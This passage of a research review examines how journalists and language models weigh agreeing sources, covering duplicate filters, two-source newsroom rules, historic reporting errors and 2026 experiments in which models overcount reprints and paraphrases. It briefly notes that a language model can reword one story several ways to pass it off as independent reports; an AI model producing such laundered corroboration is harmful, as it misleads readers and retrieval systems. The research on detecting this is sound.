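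On pairs of scientific texts, some of them rewritten by models, the method found 97% of the cases of reuse, and 92% of the pairs it flagged did contain reuse. The 92% is high partly because 70% of the test pairs contained reuse. The method also flagged 20% of the pairs without reuse, which is a high rate for a system meant to recognise independent reports.

Copying is harder to detect in news, because reporters covering the same event use many of the same names. The average gain flagged 63% of pairs of news articles about the same event, while a classifier that looked at how the gain was spread over the words flagged only 0.125%, or two pairs in 1,600. But the evaluation assumed, without checking, that none of these pairs involved copying. Given how much agency copy Metales and colleagues found, some of the articles may well have shared a source that the classifier missed. Guo and colleagues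 also caution that a positive gain doesn't prove where a text came from, because a shared topic or style can make it easier to predict too.

### Similar wording and common ancestry

In real articles, wording and origin are correlated, so it is hard to tell which one a detector responds to. Bara separated them in an experiment with the synthetic company memos described earlier. For each of 200 companies, a language model produced four revenue estimates, either all from one memo or each from a separate memo. A program then replaced the model's explanations with prepared text in either similar or dissimilar wording. The program had no access to the estimates or the original explanations, so the wording gave no information about where the estimates came from.

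Bara then ran a common type of duplicate filter, which converts each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups explanations with similar numbers. The number of groups should match the number of memos. Changing the wording from similar to dissimilar added 1.425 groups on average. Increasing the number of memos from one to four added 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

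The filter wrongly merged 62% of the pairs of reports that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had dissimilar wording. No setting brought the larger of these two error rates below 85%. These mistakes also affected the estimates. The calculated ranges contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often when reports from one memo had dissimilar wording than when their wording was similar.

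The experiment shows that the filter's count of sources can be entirely wrong with no sign of it in the output. Bara had removed every trace of the memos from the explanations, so any method that read only the explanations was bound to fail. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such filters fail on ordinary pages, where wording does carry some information about origin. But someone who wants one story to pass for five can easily use a language model to create conditions like the experiment's.

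### What provenance records cannot prove

The alternative is to use evidence from outside the text, such as agency credits, ownership registers, publication times and links to source documents. A system can use this evidence to group pages by original source instead of by outlet. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to do this as one step in judging how well an answer uses its sources. On 1,160 test cases with expert-checked labels, a four-billion-parameter model gave the correct overall verdict 84% of the time, up from 38% before training. The verdict also covers citations and the handling of conflicting sources, so these figures do not isolate how well the model traces pages to their original source.

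If a reliable record shows that a page derives only from pages the system has already counted, and its writer added no knowledge of the matter, the system can ignore the page. A record that shows two different roots is less conclusive because, as Bara points out, a record can establish the links it contains but can't rule out others. Two reporters may name different contacts who both heard the news from the same board member, and no record of the reporters' work would include that conversation. Two separate data sets may also describe the same unrepresentative group of people.

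Knowing that two pages share a source isn't enough to decide how much the second should count, since two articles can draw different facts from one filing. In *Beyond Memory Majority*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) build a system that accounts for this in a memory shared by AI agents. The system uses a recorded link between two entries as a sign that they may be redundant, and a trained network then estimates how much they overlap on the question at hand.

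Records of a story's origin can also be false. If a system gives more weight to independent reports, publishers gain by hiding where their stories came from. They can delete an agency credit, as in the edited reprints that Metales and colleagues made, or set up several outlets and present each as the origin of its own report. Outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately may leave no trace of copying. Even an accurate record can lead back to an original report that is wrong.

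Some honest sources also have good reason to keep their records private. A journalist may want to show that two reports rest on different informants without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let someone prove that two reports have no recorded root in common while keeping the roots secret. The proof would cover only recorded roots, so it could not rule out an unrecorded one, such as a board member who had spoken to both informants.

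## Newsroom sourcing rules as decision rules

Journalists also have to decide how far to trust reports whose origins they only partly know. Their best-known guide is the two-source rule, which requires a reporter who hears something from one person to confirm it with a second before publishing. Many people know the rule from *All the President's Men*, about the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate. Enkin, of the Canadian broadcaster CBC, explains that the two reporters could not name their informant Deep Throat, an FBI official, so they needed to corroborate what he told them.

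Enkin checked the codes of a number of major news organisations and found several of them imprecise about the two-source rule. Some organisations treat two sources as the default for certain kinds of information and others set no number, although people often assume that every serious newsroom follows the rule.

### What the organisations ask for

Newsrooms set their strictest requirements for sources they agree not to name. Associated Press (2024) "routinely seeks and requires more than one source" for anonymous information, and expects staff to hold a story while they try to reach additional sources. In rare cases it accepts a single source, if that source is an authoritative figure whose account is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question.

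Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, two or more sources are better than one, but the agency will publish news from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases. The source must be trusted and have direct knowledge, and the story needs special authorisation. In its 2008 handbook, Reuters told reporters that they should normally have two or three sources for anonymous information. A single source had to be a participant with first-hand knowledge or an official representative.

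The Washington Post preferred to have at least two independent sources, though a relevant document could sometimes be the second (*Washington Post note on use of confidential sources*, 2004). Senior editors could approve a story with one source after considering how reliable the source was and how the source knew the information.

In a 2016 memo, which Poynter (2016) published in full, The New York Times asked its staff for information that the paper considered reliable, ideally because of further corroboration or the source's first-hand knowledge. It did not set a required number of sources. Similarly, senior editors at the American public broadcaster NPR ask whether an anonymous source is credible, is in a position to know, and is the only way to get the information (Ashford-Grooms, 2025, *Who said that?*).

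Some rules also cover named sources. PBS asks producers, as a general rule, for two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news or controversial assertions. *Breaking News* (2009), BBC News' guidance for the BBC's website, set a general aim of two independent sources for any story, but with "no absolute rule". Editors could rely on a BBC correspondent alone, or on an Associated Press report of a Pentagon statement. The second exception is easy to justify because the claim is only that the Pentagon made the statement, not that the statement is true, and the agency's reporter was there to hear it. The guidance may have changed since.

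Pew Research Center (2002) found that the share of US news stories citing a single source rose from 20% in September 2001 to 25% in December, while the share citing four or more fell from 45% to 29%. Many of the single-source stories may not have broken any sourcing rule, because a report of a speech needs no source other than the speech.

The Post's memo and Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* both call for independent sources without defining independence. Reuters' 2008 advice to its reporters fills part of this gap. Reuters told them to seek at least one source from each side of a deal or dispute, which makes it less likely that both sources have the same motive to mislead. It also warned them against citing one person several times in different guises.

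The Associated Press requires a manager to know a source's identity, and the New York Times requires at least one editor to know it. An editor who knows two sources' identities can check whether they are independent by asking if one told the other. Readers can't make that check, and neither can a retrieval system that finds the published article.

### Two sources in the running example

With the running example's prior of 0.2 and cut-off of 0.9, the sources need a combined likelihood ratio above 36. A source that is right 95% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19. One such source raises the probability of a resignation to 0.83, and two independent ones raise it to 0.99. A newsroom that required two sources would make the right decision in both cases.

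If each source is right 70% of the time, two sources raise the probability that the story is true to only 0.58, yet the same newsroom would still publish it. For this prior and cut-off, two is the correct number only if each source's reliability is between 0.857 and 0.973. One source is enough above that range, and more than two are needed below it.

Requiring direct knowledge keeps sources inside that range. Suppose a first-hand witness is right 95% of the time, and each retelling passes the news on correctly with probability 0.9. Someone who heard it from the witness then has a reliability of 0.86, and someone who heard it from that person has a reliability of 0.79. Two independent second-hand sources just pass the cut-off, at 0.904, but two independent third-hand sources reach only 0.78. Reuters likewise told its reporters that reliability declines with distance from the event.

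Reliable sources can also pass when there is some doubt about their independence. Two agreeing sources of reliability 0.95 still pass if the initial probability that the second was only repeating the first was below about 49%.

### What a fixed count leaves out

The number of sources a claim needs depends on the sources themselves, how plausible the claim is, and how serious a mistake would be. The table gives the minimum number of independent, agreeing sources needed to pass the cut-off in each of four situations.

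| Reliability of each source | Running example (prior 0.2, cut-off 0.9) | More plausible claim (prior 0.5, cut-off 0.9) | Surprising claim (prior 0.01, cut-off 0.9) | Higher stakes (prior 0.2, cut-off 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two sources is the right number in four of the sixteen cases and too few in nine, including every case with a reliability of 0.7.

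Editors adjust for these factors informally. Clifton, an editor quoted in Poynter (2005), thought the two-source rule made a lot of sense but would consider running a story from one exceptionally credible source. If that source accused someone of a crime, Clifton might not publish it. In its guidance, the BBC let editors run a British story from the Press Association, the national news agency, but told them to be careful with details such as a specific death toll. The agency's early figures are more likely to be wrong than its report that something happened.

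A count of confirmations also leaves out how many people the reporter asked. Suppose a reporter has five contacts, each right 70% of the time, calls them until two confirm the resignation, and tells the editor only about those two. The probability that at least two of the five will confirm it is 0.97 if the executive has resigned and 0.47 if not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.1, and the probability of a resignation is 0.34, compared with 0.58 if the reporter had asked only two contacts and both had confirmed it. With contacts who are right 95% of the time, the same method still gives 0.92. Reuters advises reporters to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them, which counters this bias if they also tell the editor about denials.

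These omissions give a newsroom a rule that people can apply under pressure and check afterwards. An editor can find out in a few minutes whether a reporter has two sources, but it would take a record of hundreds of past tips to tell whether a source is right 95% or 98% of the time. That difference decides the case, because one source raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.83 at the lower figure and 0.92 at the higher. A reporter who badly wants to publish could choose the higher figure in good faith, but would find it much harder to believe that one source is two.

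The rule's remaining loose terms weaken that protection, because an eager reporter can still argue that two sources are independent or that a single source is good enough to be an exception. Two well-known errors happened in roughly these ways.

### Two sources for a death that had not happened

On 8 January 2011, a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. NPR reported in its 2:01 p.m. Eastern newscast that she had died, but she was in surgery and survived. Meyer (2011), NPR's executive editor for news, apologised in *Editor's Note on NPR's Giffords Coverage* and explained that the information had come from two governmental sources, one in the county sheriff's department and the other in the office of a member of Congress.

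NPR's ombudsman, Alicia Shepard, then traced those sources' information and found that neither had accurate, first-hand knowledge (quoted in MPR News, 2011). The congressional source had heard of the death in a meeting on Capitol Hill. Moran, who had supplied some of the information, attributed it to law enforcement sources, a reporter at the Arizona radio station KJZZ, and "very early reports on NPR.org". NPR's story may therefore have relied partly on NPR's own coverage. This is circular reporting, in which a publisher's claim comes back to it through other sources and appears to be confirmation.

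Having two sources also led NPR to dismiss better evidence. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) recounts how a friend of Giffords, who was outside the operating room with Giffords' mother, phoned NPR correspondent Ted Robbins to say that Giffords was alive. Robbins called NPR at once and learned that it was standing by its story because it had two sources.

To illustrate the size of this mistake, suppose that death and survival were equally likely before any report, that each of NPR's two sources had a reliability of 0.7, and that the friend's account had one of 0.95. The probability of death given all three reports would be 0.22 if they were independent, and 0.11 if NPR's sources were repeating one rumour. NPR's Scott Simon objected that police and politicians were unlikely to know more than the hospital, and that two people who aren't in a position to know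 something are not reliable sources for it.

The false report soon appeared to have more support. At 2:18 p.m., according to TVNewsCheck, Bret Baier of Fox News announced that NPR and one of his own sources were reporting the death. CNN also used NPR's report, and its reporter quickly added that CNN had confirmed it. Within about twenty minutes, a viewer could have counted three broadcasters reporting the death, although two of them were relying partly on NPR.

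Shepard thought NPR should have asked each source, "How do you know that?" The question tests both reliability and independence. A source who answers "I saw the surgeon's report" has direct knowledge, unlike one who answers "people here are saying so." If two sources name the same person in reply, the reporter has learned that both accounts come from that person.

Official confirmation can also be circular. In 2004 the New York Times published an editors' note about its coverage before the invasion of Iraq, which had relied in part on Iraqi exiles who wanted regime change. According to *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (The New York Times, 2004), US officials convinced of the need to intervene had often "eagerly confirmed" the exiles' accounts, and later acknowledged that they had sometimes fallen for misinformation from the same exiles. An exile and an official had different jobs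 and employers, but they could still share a motive, and their information could have the same origin. Enkin cites the paper's reporting on Iraqi weapons as an example of relying on one source, which is an accurate description wherever the official was repeating the exile's account.

### One official on a missile strike

In November 2022, an explosion killed two people in Poland, near the border with Ukraine. The Associated Press sent out a one-sentence story, reproduced in ScheerPost's *Why Is AP Still Protecting the Source Behind Its False Russia Bombed* (2022), that cited a senior US intelligence official as saying Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. This implied that Russia had struck a NATO member. The missile was most likely one that Ukraine had fired to defend itself against a Russian attack.

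The Associated Press fired a reporter and reviewed its sourcing rules after an error in a story about a missile strike in Poland. Its policy already called for a second source to corroborate confidential information, with exceptions made case by case, according to the Free Speech Center's *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile strike error*. The story also lacked a reporter's byline, which the agency requires on stories with anonymous sources. The policy would probably have prevented the error if everyone had followed it.

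The official's rank may have made an exception seem reasonable. In the running example, one source with a reliability of 0.98 would be enough, and a senior intelligence official might seem that reliable. But a claim that could draw NATO into a war needs a much higher cut-off than news of a resignation. With a cut-off of 0.99, even two sources with a reliability of 0.95 are not enough. An official may also be less reliable than usual in the first hours after an explosion, when the assessment they pass on may be preliminary.

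Adding a second official would have met the required number of sources, but that official might have been reading the same assessment. Someone with different evidence, such as an investigator at the site or an analyst of radar tracks, would have been a better second source.

### Grading source and information separately

Intelligence services often judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information, whereas a count of sources combines the two. Under the Admiralty code, which NATO countries have long used, an analyst gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge the source or the information, respectively.

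An unconfirmed report from a usually reliable source might be rated B3, and an unreliable source's report that turns out to match good evidence might be rated E1. The official in the Polish case might well have earned an A or a B. But the claim could not have earned a 1 without another source, so the official's standing could not have counted as confirmation.

Reuters ranks sources but has no equivalent scale for information. Its 2008 handbook ranked a Reuters journalist at the scene first, then a named source, then unnamed sources in order of authority. That authority depended on the subject, so a foreign minister counted as authoritative on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. An analyst using the Admiralty code would need the same limit, because a single letter for a source can hide large differences in reliability between subjects.

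The letter roughly corresponds to a hearer's trust in a source before a report, and the number reflects how well the report fits with other information. The models of Bovens and Hartmann and of Olsson update both at once, but recording them separately lets a later reader see which of them supported a conclusion. The grades F and 6, which mean "cannot be judged", are also useful. A system that instead gives unknown sites a reliability of 0.5 stores the same number for a site it has never seen and one it has found to be no better than a coin toss.

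Grading the source and the information separately doesn't solve the problem of sources that share an origin. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, but a grader who mistook officials for independent sources could have given the Iraqi exiles' accounts a 1 once those officials confirmed them. There is also no agreed way to combine a B3 with a C2, because the grades are not probabilities. An editor or a retrieval system would still need a rule for turning grades into a decision.

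### Between publishing and silence

A newsroom that can't confirm a story has options besides running it as fact or dropping it. The most common is to attribute the story to its source, so that the newsroom claims only that the source reported it, which it can support. In the running example, the probability of a resignation given a single page is 0.37, but a reader can be almost certain that the page reports one.

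Reuters requires its journalists to name any outlet whose report they pick up, even a rival. In 2008 it also told them to see the report themselves rather than rely on a trader's account of it, to try to check it, and to say so if they could not confirm it. Before the Associated Press uses another outlet's anonymous material, it tries to get the information on the record or confirm it independently. If it can do neither and still publishes, it names the outlet and includes the outlet's description of its source. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources* gives broadcasters similar advice.

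Such attribution records where a story came from. If four newspapers name the agency whose story they reprint, a reader can see that all five versions come from one source. If one of them changes "the agency reports" to "reports suggest", the reader can no longer see this. Reuters told its journalists not to base a story on "reports" or "unconfirmed reports", and BBC News' *News Online Guidance* warned that "reportedly" doesn't count as clear attribution. Similarly, a language model that writes "several outlets report" when all of them cite one agency makes a true statement that suggests more support than there is.

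Attribution can also mislead. Baier named NPR on the air but presented its report alongside his own source as further evidence of the death. Readers may also think a newsroom endorses an attributed claim because it chose to repeat it. The BBC's guidance therefore required breaking stories with one source to make clear that they were unconfirmed.

A hedge has to stay attached to the claim it qualifies. During the Giffords coverage, NPR's news blog also carried the report of her death, attributed to an unnamed source in the sheriff's office. Shepard praised the blog's author for repeatedly warning that nothing was certain. MPR News disagreed because the warning was in the blog's first entry, which newer entries had pushed to the bottom of the page, and the entry about the death had no warning. Retrieval systems that split pages into short passages can separate a claim from its warning in the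 same way.

A newsroom can also hold the story. The Associated Press expects this while its reporters look for further sources, and the New York Times requires it when a story rests entirely on anonymous sources and no senior editor has specifically approved it. The Times accepted in its memo that this would sometimes mean losing a scoop. Waiting is most useful when better evidence will arrive soon. For example, a US-listed company normally has to disclose a chief executive's departure to the securities regulator within four business days, so a reporter who waits that long will usually have either the filing or a good reason to doubt the story.

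Looking for that better evidence directly is often more productive than collecting more reports of the same kind. If two independent pages of reliability 0.7 report the resignation, a third such page would raise its probability only from 0.58 to 0.76. A regulatory filing that is right 99% of the time would raise it to 0.99, and a first-hand witness with a reliability of 0.95, such as a board member who was at the meeting, would raise it to 0.96. If one page turned out to be a copy of the other, the probability would still be 0.98 with the filing or 0.92 with the witness, as long as the filing or witness was not the source of the original story.

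## How language models weigh agreeing sources

A language model reading five retrieved pages usually can't ask the sources how they know something, as a reporter could. Unless its developers have given it something like a two-source rule, the weight it gives to agreement depends on what it learned in training. Several experiments published in 2026 measured that weight. Some models treated reprints almost as independent reports, while others combined dependent reports with errors below a thousandth. Much of the difference in results arose because some prompts revealed more than others about where the reports came from.

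### Pages with no visible origin

Naphade collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web passages for each. The passages had no web address or date, so the models could judge them only by their text.

Naphade recorded each model's answers to a sample of 200 questions without any documents, then supplied up to ten documents that argued for the opposite answer. In one version the documents were all different, and in the other they were all paraphrases of a single document. The last two columns of the table give the average number of documents needed to reverse an answer, counting only answers that reversed.

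| Model | Answers reversed, different documents | Answers reversed, paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

In all four models, ten paraphrases of one argument reversed more answers than different documents did, although the paraphrases deserve little more weight than the argument itself. On Llama-3.1-70B, different documents reversed more answers when there were only one or two, but the paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly.

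The gap between the two versions is an imperfect measure of double counting. An automatic rater classed three quarters of the documents as weak evidence, so a varied set may have mixed good arguments with poor ones. Some of the different documents may also have drawn on the same source. The number of paraphrases needed to reverse an answer is better evidence. It averaged about two, so on many questions the first version of an argument left the answer unchanged and a later version reversed it.

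Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document on each side. Different documents then kept more of their influence on Llama-3.1-70B than paraphrases did, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

A paraphrase might also persuade by putting an argument more clearly. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) ruled this out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* by keeping the words fixed. They gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four 40-word records. Splitting the text raised the relative probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four records from separate sources into one lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Both effects had the same direction in a control that matched the prompts' layout and length.

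Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of length alone by extending a single record from 40 words to 160. In seven of eight comparisons, this changed the answer less than splitting the 160 words into four records did. Retrieval systems routinely cut pages into passages, so a developer who chooses shorter passages may unintentionally give a long page the weight of several sources.

Adding copies of a document doesn't always change a model's answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues that used questions about fictional facts. Duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved the answers, but more varied documents improved them a great deal. Repetition seems to matter most when a question is contested or the model has little other information.

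### Reprints about invented people

A model's existing knowledge can hide how it counts reports. Metales and colleagues therefore wrote claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented outlets. Four models judged the claims True or False. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the 80 false claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

| Judge | One report | Three reprints, three outlets | Ten reprints, ten outlets | Three reprints, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
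|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Three reprints of a report led Llama 3.2 to accept 52 claims it had rejected after one report, and phi4 to accept 55. Under a count-once rule, the reprints would have had the same effect as the one report. Neither model switched from accepting a claim to rejecting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to True on 22 claims and to False on 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so the reprints could have little further effect.

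The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they couldn't distinguish them from the false ones. The table reports the share of claims accepted, so the judges' confidence may have changed less than the table suggests. A judge whose confidence in every claim rose from 0.45 to 0.55 would go from accepting none to accepting all. Still, exact copies shouldn't raise a judge's confidence at all.

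Llama 3.2 responded only to the number of outlets, and accepted none of the claims when the three reprints came from one outlet. phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. Much real copying involves several outlets. Acceptance did not rise when the identical reports came from well-known outlets (Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News). It fell to 0.55 for phi4 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because identical text from three rivals looks suspicious.

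Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording. Different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, so it is reasonable for a model to give such reports more weight than reprints. But accepting every claim is risky when anyone can use a language model to word a story three ways.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten reprints than with three. Suspicion of copying could make a Bayesian less confident as unanimous reports accumulate, but it probably doesn't explain this drop, because neither model changed its answers significantly when a note in the prompt identified the reports as reprints of one story. For phi4, some of the drop came from answers that hit the length limit before giving a verdict. Excluding them raises its acceptance rate with ten reprints from 0.50 to 0.61.

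A chief executive's resignation differs from these claims because a model may have learned in training that the executive holds the job. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims that contradicted facts the models had probably learned. Compared with the claim alone, three reprints raised acceptance from 0.07 to 0.24 for phi4 and from 0.06 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were just as resistant to genuine changes in such facts, with phi4 accepting 20% of the true updates after three reprints and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepting 11%. A model's training can therefore make it reject real news as well as repeated falsehoods.

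The effect on abstention was clearest when the judges could also answer Unsure:

| Judge and evidence | True | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| phi4, one report | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| phi4, three reprints | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one report | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reprints | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three different wordings | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both models usually declined to judge from a single unverified report, as a cautious system should. They answered more often when shown reprints of the report, although the evidence was no better. A system with this weakness might pass an abstention test with one document per question but fail when a search returns the same document three times.

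### Two papers from one clinical trial

Reprints are easy to recognise as dependent sources. In medicine, a single trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of a subgroup. The later paper may contain new findings, but they come from the same trial.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models make this distinction. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency, and the model began with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In one request, they asked the model which of two further papers came from an independent study. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial called ARISE. In another request, they gave the model just one of these papers and asked it to assess the combined evidence, including whether the new paper was independent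 corroboration. The model didn't see its answers to earlier requests.

In the three original cases of this kind, GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all 30 requests that asked about it directly. But when it assessed the combined evidence, it wrongly marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 requests. It correctly handled exact repeats and controls with nothing new in all 45 requests across nine cases. It could therefore recognise both literal copies and shared trials, but it didn't account for the shared trial when combining the evidence.

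Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B made the same mistake in both of the original cases where it gave usable answers, and Ministral-3-8B made it in one. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 identified the independent trial in half of the requests, the same result a model would get by always choosing the option in the same position. The researchers rejected many of the smaller models' outputs for breaking the required format, so comparisons between models are uncertain.

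GPT-5.5 made the error in all 15 requests, but this evidence is also narrower than it looks because the requests repeat three medical cases five times each. The repetition mainly shows that the error is stable. In two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the error four times out of five. Krishna and colleagues measured whether the model labelled the paper as independent, so their results don't show how much unwarranted confidence came with a wrong label. But the label alone could cause a wrong decision in a system that counts corroborating studies before it answers.

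### When the prompt traces every report

In real papers, a reader has to infer from titles and details that two reports come from the same trial. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) instead stated the origin of each report in their prompts. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which observers made records and messengers passed them on without adding anything. The prompts also gave each observer's past accuracy, either seven or four correct out of eight. Thirteen models then chose between two possible answers.

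The researchers changed one feature at a time and recorded how many percentage points the models' choices shifted. In the main test of independence, they compared reports from separate records with reports from a shared one, and also varied the observers' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence. In a second series of tests, they first repeated a message, then added a second messenger with the same record, and finally gave that messenger a separate record. The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Negative numbers indicate a shift in the opposite direction.

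| Model | Separate records, main test | Repeating a message | Adding a messenger | Giving that messenger a separate record | Swapping the observers' past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.7 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 | 100.0 |
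| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

All six models correctly answered at least 97% of direct questions about the reports' provenance, so differences in recognising provenance can't explain such large differences in how they used it.

GPT-5.4 came closest to counting each original record once. Repeating a record, through the same messenger or a new one, hardly affected its choices, while adding a separate record changed them a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.7, repetition and an extra messenger together had as much effect as a separate record.

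Independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in the second series but by only 0.7 points in the main test. Its effect in the main test could not have exceeded 5.7 points, because changing the observers' past accuracy already shifted the choices by 94.3 points. The 0.7 figure is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored independence. Relying on past accuracy was sensible, because the less accurate observers had been right only half the time.

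A model can respond strongly to whether sources are independent and still judge them poorly. GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed when the more and less accurate observers swapped track records, although it could identify the better one. A system that weighed web pages this way might give too much credit to several independent sites that are all unreliable.

A model's choices also give less information than its probabilities would. If two answers start out equally likely, one report from an observer who is right seven times out of eight raises the probability of the reported answer to 0.88, and two independent reports raise it to 0.98. A model should choose that answer in both cases, so its choice might not change even if it weighed the second report correctly. A system that abstains below a probability of 0.9 would need to distinguish the two cases. Zhang and colleagues did not mark the choices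 as right or wrong, because the conflicting reports did not settle which answer was true.

The researchers also wrote 80 scenarios in more natural prose. In the main test of independence, the effect for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 55.0 points to 32.1, while GPT-5.4's was 70.6, almost the same as before. So the way a text describes its sources affects some models much more than others.

### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

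Shao and colleagues asked models for probabilities, which they could compare with exact answers. Two independent sources each led to three reports, and each report was right with probability 0.65. The prompt gave the prior, the reports and their sources, and the correlation between reports from the same source. Each model's answers implied that three agreeing reports from one source were worth some number of independent reports. The table shows that number for each model when it had no instruction about how to count the reports.

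| Correlation within a source | Exact worth | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but two of the 2,976 test cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Both models gave copies and paraphrases almost the same weight, with a difference of at most 0.0006. Each report's origin was explicit in these prompts, so different wording was no reason to suspect a new source.

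Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted reports from the same source at every level of correlation. When reports from one source were always right or wrong together, three of them should have counted as one independent report, but the model gave them the weight of 2.9. If all six reports agreed and the two answers started out equally likely, that weight would imply a probability of 0.97 instead of the correct 0.78. A system with a cut-off of 0.9 would then answer when it should abstain. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5.

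GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, giving the reports too little weight. It repeated the prior in about half of its answers and, on average, moved only 28% as far as the evidence warranted (measured in log-odds). At a correlation of 0.3, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 0.67 independent reports. A model like this is unlikely to be misled by copied reports, but it would also abstain when good independent evidence justified an answer.

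In a later version of the test, the prompt described the correlation in words and gave no figures for the errors of the sources or the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact probability in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, compared with all 998 when they had the numbers. The exact answer can't be calculated from the words alone, so the shortfall isn't necessarily an error. When the correlation should have made three agreeing reports worth 1.70 independent ones, Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.86, so it still made roughly the right adjustment.

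### Why the results differ

Overcounting tended to be worst when the prompt said least about where the reports came from. But the experiments with the most explicit prompts also included some of the newest models, so comparing experiments can't show whether the prompts or the models explain the difference.

Comparisons within an experiment are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims about invented people after three reprints, but only 1% when a table in the prompt showed that all three had the same source. In the test that supplied all the probabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted the same information very differently, so stating the provenance clearly isn't enough by itself.

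Size may not fully explain the difference between those two models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write out some working in its reply. When Shao and colleagues added a sentence telling it not to, its average reply shrank from 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and the number of its answers matching the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. They ran that version later, so the added sentence may not account for the whole drop.

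Reasoning can't make up for missing information, however. In Naphade's experiments, asking models to reason step by step hardly changed their answers, perhaps because the prompts gave them so little to reason about. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the information it has. In the medical cases, GPT-5.5 counted the same trial twice even though it was allowed a moderate amount of reasoning. Shared origin was one consideration in a longer assessment in those cases, whereas the probability test required only the correct weighting.

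Retrieved news pages are closer to the less favourable cases. They may credit an agency or quote the same press release, but they seldom give the story's full history and never state how their errors are correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have shown that they can do the calculation once someone has identified the sources, but identifying them is often harder.

### People make similar mistakes

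Shao and colleagues relate double counting in language models to two biases found in people. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had participants estimate an unknown number from several pieces of information, some of which overlapped. Many treated the overlapping information as if it were independent, so their estimates moved too far. Others made nearly the right correction. Participants differed widely, much as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 do.

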